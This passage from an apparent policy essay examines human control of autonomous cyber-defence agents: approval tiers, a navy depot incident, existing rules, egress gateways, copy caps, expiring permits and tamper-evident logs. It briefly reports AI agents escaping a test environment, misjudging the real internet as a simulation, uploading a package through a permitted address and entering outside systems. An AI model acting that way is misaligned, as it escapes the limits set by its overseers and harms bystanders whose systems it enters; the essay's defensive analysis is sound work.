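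Confidence and risk are the weak parts of this test if the agent estimates them itself. Claude Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation, and a confidence threshold would not have stopped it. A separate program can measure elapsed time, and also externality if the operators define it as any contact with a machine that isn't on the permitted list.

### One incident, from alert to request

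The seven external actions described earlier, from receiving shared data to disabling an adversary's system, need different levels of approval. The table gives one possible scheme for a military agent.

| Action | Who approves it | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving shared threat data | Standing permission | Continuous use |
| Scanning the public internet | Standing permission | A fixed number of requests a day, with no attempt to log in |
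| Running decoys that report back | Unit commander, before anyone plants them | One design; a file that runs code on the thief's computer needs approval for entry |
| Taking over an abandoned address | Unit commander, with a lawyer | One address, for listening only |
| Entering an intermediary's machine | Head of the cyber command, after consulting the foreign ministry and, where possible, asking the owner | One machine and one purpose, for a few hours |
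| Entering the adversary's own network | Defence minister, after consulting the foreign minister and the intelligence agencies | One network, for a fixed period |
| Disabling something there | Head of government | One system and one effect |

If no answer comes, the agent must treat the request as refused.

Suppose an agent protects the network of a navy's supply depot. At 02:14 the account of a clerk on leave starts copying a database of fuel deliveries. The agent locks the account, isolates the server and blocks the address the login came from. These actions are all inside the perimeter and need no approval, and by 02:15 the copying has stopped.

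The agent then checks the address against shared threat data, which identifies it as a home router in Portugal that other victims have reported. A scan shows that the router runs outdated software. It might well accept its factory password, but trying the password would mean entering a bystander's machine, so the agent goes no further.

At 03:40, someone opens a stolen decoy document that the unit commander had approved months earlier. The document loads an image from the depot's website, and the request for that image comes from a rented server in Chile. The server's connection logs might show who the thief is and which other organisations have lost data, but the agent would have to break in to read them. It therefore drafts a request for permission to enter the server.

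A useful request would give the evidence linking the server to the theft, the exact action proposed (copy the logs and change nothing), a time limit, and the risk of waiting. It would also list what the agent has not established, such as who rents the server and whether other customers share it. The duty officer reads it at 03:50. Since the theft has stopped, the officer first contacts the hosting company and Chile's national cyber response team. If they refuse to help, the request goes to the head of the cyber command with the refusal attached.

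The thief may erase the server in the meantime, and the navy may never learn who was responsible. That would be a loss of intelligence, but waiting does not make the depot less safe. The procedure weakens the fourth premise because it gives people back the chance to intervene, which autonomy removes. It would fail if the officer approved every request without reading it, or if the agent's evidence were false.

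### What existing rules cover

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the best-known American rule on autonomous weapons, exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The rule, usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and sets out guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. Because of the exemption, an agent that disables a foreign server does not have to pass the review required for an armed drone, although it would still need a mission order.

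On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for a policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version, and any newer rules for cyber agents may be secret. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A commander could meet that standard by noticing a wrongful intrusion and ending it, but a foreign government might already have found it by then.

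A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a hurried revision if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The House and Senate have each drafted provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's version is more specific than the House's, which leaves more to the Pentagon.

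Other American guidance varies in how much human control it requires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, although the Pentagon says a human always makes critical operational decisions. The Pentagon is stricter about its own software. Since September 2026, a person has had to approve any AI-made change to code that is critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. There is no equivalent public rule for an agent that changes a foreign government's software. Dotterrer and colleagues found that earlier executive orders encouraging AI in cyber defence had produced no new policies, laws or authorities for using it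 in cyber operations.

Britain and NATO have general rules for military AI. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, a British rule of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both standards are vague enough that one officer supervising 500 agents might claim to meet them. Neither Britain nor NATO appears to have published a rule specifically for cyber agents in 2025 or 2026.

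The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) identify a second gap that affects civilian agents. European law mainly requires checks before products go on sale, but an agent may behave differently once it has new tools or reads hostile text. They recommend controls while the agent is running, including logs, reports of autonomous failures, limits on its actions, and a power to suspend it. These controls could stop a hospital's security product from hacking back, for example, but an army's agent would remain outside the act.

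For high-risk deployments, Csernatoni and Pawlak also want political approval and a documented risk assessment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, makes a similar proposal for high-risk offensive operations, which its researchers explain in the Just Security article discussed earlier. Both proposals depend on somebody recognising the risk beforehand. Copying logs from the Chilean server might look harmless until the navy learned that it also supported an airport. Requiring approval for every entry avoids this problem but creates more requests.

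### Boundaries outside the agent

A written instruction is a weak boundary because the agent interprets it. A stronger design passes all the agent's outgoing traffic through a separate gateway that allows connections only to listed machines. The owner can also keep exploits and passwords in a locked store that releases them only for use on one approved machine. An agent that misread its orders would then lack the means to act on the mistake. These controls make unauthorised entry less likely, but the gateway will also block some legitimate work whenever a cloud service changes its addresses.

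An agent might break through the gateway, as OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. The IAPS researchers warn against relying on technical safeguards alone, since the most capable agents would be built to defeat them. An agent could also do harm through a permitted address, as Mythos 5 did when it uploaded its package to PyPI. The gateway would therefore have to check whether the agent is downloading or uploading, as well as which address it is contacting.

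Another kind of limit caps how many copies of a program can work at once. Suppose every copy of a clean-up program makes two more copies each hour. After ten hours, one copy has become 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If each copy needs a permit from a central server, and the server issues only 20, there can never be more than 20 working copies. Welchia had an expiry date but no cap. A cap weakens the claim that autonomy multiplies mistakes, but it also rules out an automatic response to a fast worm, because that response would have to reach a very large number of machines.

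Designers could leave code for deleting or changing files out of an agent sent only to collect information. This might help a foreign technician recognise the agent's purpose, so it is relevant to the second premise, that defensive entry looks like preparation for attack. The technician would find an agent that also accepted no updates more convincing, but its owner could not repair a fault in it.

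Logs will help to explain an accident only if the other government can trust them. Yazdinejad and colleagues want each record to link the event, the data the agent saw, its assessment and its action to the versions of the model and the rules then in force. Each entry can contain a cryptographic fingerprint calculated from the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every fingerprint after it. If a government lodged the latest fingerprint with a neutral body every hour, a rival could later check that nobody had rewritten the log.

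A log written by the agent cannot show that the agent recorded everything. A second log at the gateway would help, because the agent does not write it. Governments may still refuse to show either log, since a complete account of an intrusion reveals how it worked and what the intruder was looking for.

### Stopping an agent that has lost contact

An ordinary stop command does not work if the agent cannot receive it, so engineers usually require the agent to have regularly renewed permission to continue. For example, its command server might send a signed permit every ten minutes, each valid for fifteen. The software that runs the agent checks the permit before every action. Once the permit expires, the software closes the agent's connections, removes its files and shuts it down. If the link fails, the agent stops within fifteen minutes.

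Regular messages make an agent easier to find, so a spy agency would be reluctant to use them. An adversary could also end the operation by cutting the link, or alter the captured program to ignore its expiry time. Stopping halfway through a change might leave a router unusable, so designers have to make each step either finish or undo itself. These problems are tolerable outside the perimeter, where an agent that stops too early mostly loses information.

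An agent that stops working whenever it loses contact would be dangerous inside its own network, because an attacker could disable the defence by jamming its communications. For this reason, the NATO research group's agent for battlefield devices is meant to keep working when it is cut off. A sensible default is for an agent that loses contact to keep defending its own machines but stop everything it is doing elsewhere.

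Who controls the stop command also matters. The White House's memorandum says that no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that the government's missions depend on, unless the government knows and approves. The government has a good reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise shut down a weapon in wartime. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault, as Anthropic did by searching its own records, could only warn the government and wait for approval to disable the system or make a material change.

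### Hotlines, notification and nuclear systems

If an agent enters the wrong system, a quick warning from the agent's owner may stop the victim from treating the intrusion as an attack. The owner could identify the program, explain how to remove it and promise not to use what it had collected. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion, so an owner that monitors its agents may well find out before the victim does. A warning weakens the third premise, that the victim may respond as if attacked, and the fifth, that the responses will build on each other.

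The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk reduction centres, which already exchanged notices about missiles, for messages about cyber incidents. The United States reportedly used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the US presidential election. But such a channel does not make messages credible, and a government that received an apology for a stray agent might suspect that the sender was protecting a second, undiscovered one. The sender would also have to admit to an intrusion and give up a tool, so it would be tempted to remove the agent secretly.

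Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a more routine kind of coordination, in which operators in neighbouring countries would agree in advance which automatic actions were acceptable, what common terms meant and whom to notify. Such an agreement suits two power companies that share a transmission line and both want to avoid a blackout, but it is much less likely between rival intelligence services.

The IAPS researchers want states to promise to keep agents out of nuclear command systems, which would address the most dangerous misunderstanding. Csernatoni and Pawlak would also prohibit targeting hospitals and civilian critical infrastructure. There are precedents for such narrow promises. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control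 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

An agent would need a similar list to avoid nuclear networks, but a state that gave its rival such a list would be showing it what to target. Some of those networks also serve conventional forces. A government could avoid both difficulties by keeping its agents out of every military network in a nuclear-armed state. That would be a serious drawback, because many of the hackers it most wants to watch work for those militaries.

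The UN's working group on cyber security ended in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which decides by consensus. It inherits a directory that helps officials find their counterparts abroad, and eleven voluntary norms from 2015. Under one norm, states should not "intentionally" damage critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations. A blackout caused by a stray agent might not breach this norm, because nobody intended the damage. Yazdinejad and colleagues identify this reliance on human intent as a general weakness of the UN norms. They add that private companies will run most defensive agents, while the norms focus on conduct attributable to states.

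The new body could agree that a state is responsible for accidents its agents cause, or that it should report them. A ban is much less likely. The IAPS researchers note that attempts at cyber arms control have made little progress, and that states have not concluded a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons despite far more public pressure for one.

### Speed, routine approval and secrecy

Requiring human approval may remove the speed that justified using the agent. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which people lose the benefit of automation if they verify every action, but let errors accumulate unnoticed if they verify too rarely. The depot example suggests that this dilemma is much less severe if the rules depend on where the agent acts. Blocking the thief took under a minute and gave the officer several hours to decide what to do about Chile.

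Local blocking cannot stop a large flood of traffic, but the victim can arrange in advance for its internet provider to filter the traffic upstream, on the provider's own equipment and with its consent. The most difficult case is one in which only breaking into a foreign server within minutes would save lives. A strict approval rule would forbid the agent to act, and the rule's defenders have to accept that people could die as a result. They can reply that the agent's judgements about ownership, side effects and urgency would be least reliable in this case.

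People may also approve requests out of habit. The 2,000 foreign entries a year imagined earlier would take one officer about 1,000 hours to review at half an hour each, roughly half a full-time job. If the agent asked permission for each of 50 steps per entry, the officer would face 100,000 requests, or about one a minute throughout the working year. If 40 of the 2,000 entries rest on a serious mistake, a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes would miss 4, while a bored one who catches 30% would miss 28. Reviewing whole entries is therefore better than reviewing single steps.

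Supervisors can also test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test staff, and a cyber command could similarly mix in false requests that a careful officer should refuse. This would reveal carelessness, but it would not help an attentive officer whose only information comes from the agent, so at least some of the evidence should come from another source, such as the hosting company.

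Rivals may not adopt similar limits. Most of the technical limits would still be useful, because a state benefits from stopping its own agent from wiping the wrong server, whatever its rivals do. Reciprocity matters more for promises about targets, because a state that kept its agents out of foreign military networks might lose warning of an attack while its rival kept monitoring the state's own networks.

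Nobody can verify such promises directly, because states hide their intrusions, inspectors would need access to the most secret parts of a cyber command, and software cannot be counted the way missile silos can. Domestic oversight could partly substitute, with a parliamentary committee or an independent commission like Japan's inspecting the gateway, the approvals and the logs, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust the findings. Rivals would have to judge compliance mainly by which intrusions they no longer found.

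A simpler policy is to allow full autonomy inside the perimeter and none outside it. The agent can still act quickly where seconds count, and it never has to judge foreign systems at machine speed. A rival cannot verify this policy either, but the owner's inspectors can, by checking that the gateway has passed no connection the agent was not allowed to make. Human operators could still enter foreign networks under a mission order, using software to prepare the work, as the Dutch team did when it watched Cozy Bear.

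The main drawback is that many routers would stay infected while officials approved clean-ups one by one. The policy also relies on an accurate list of permitted machines. A mistake in that list could still send an agent into a stranger's computer, where it would have full authority to act.
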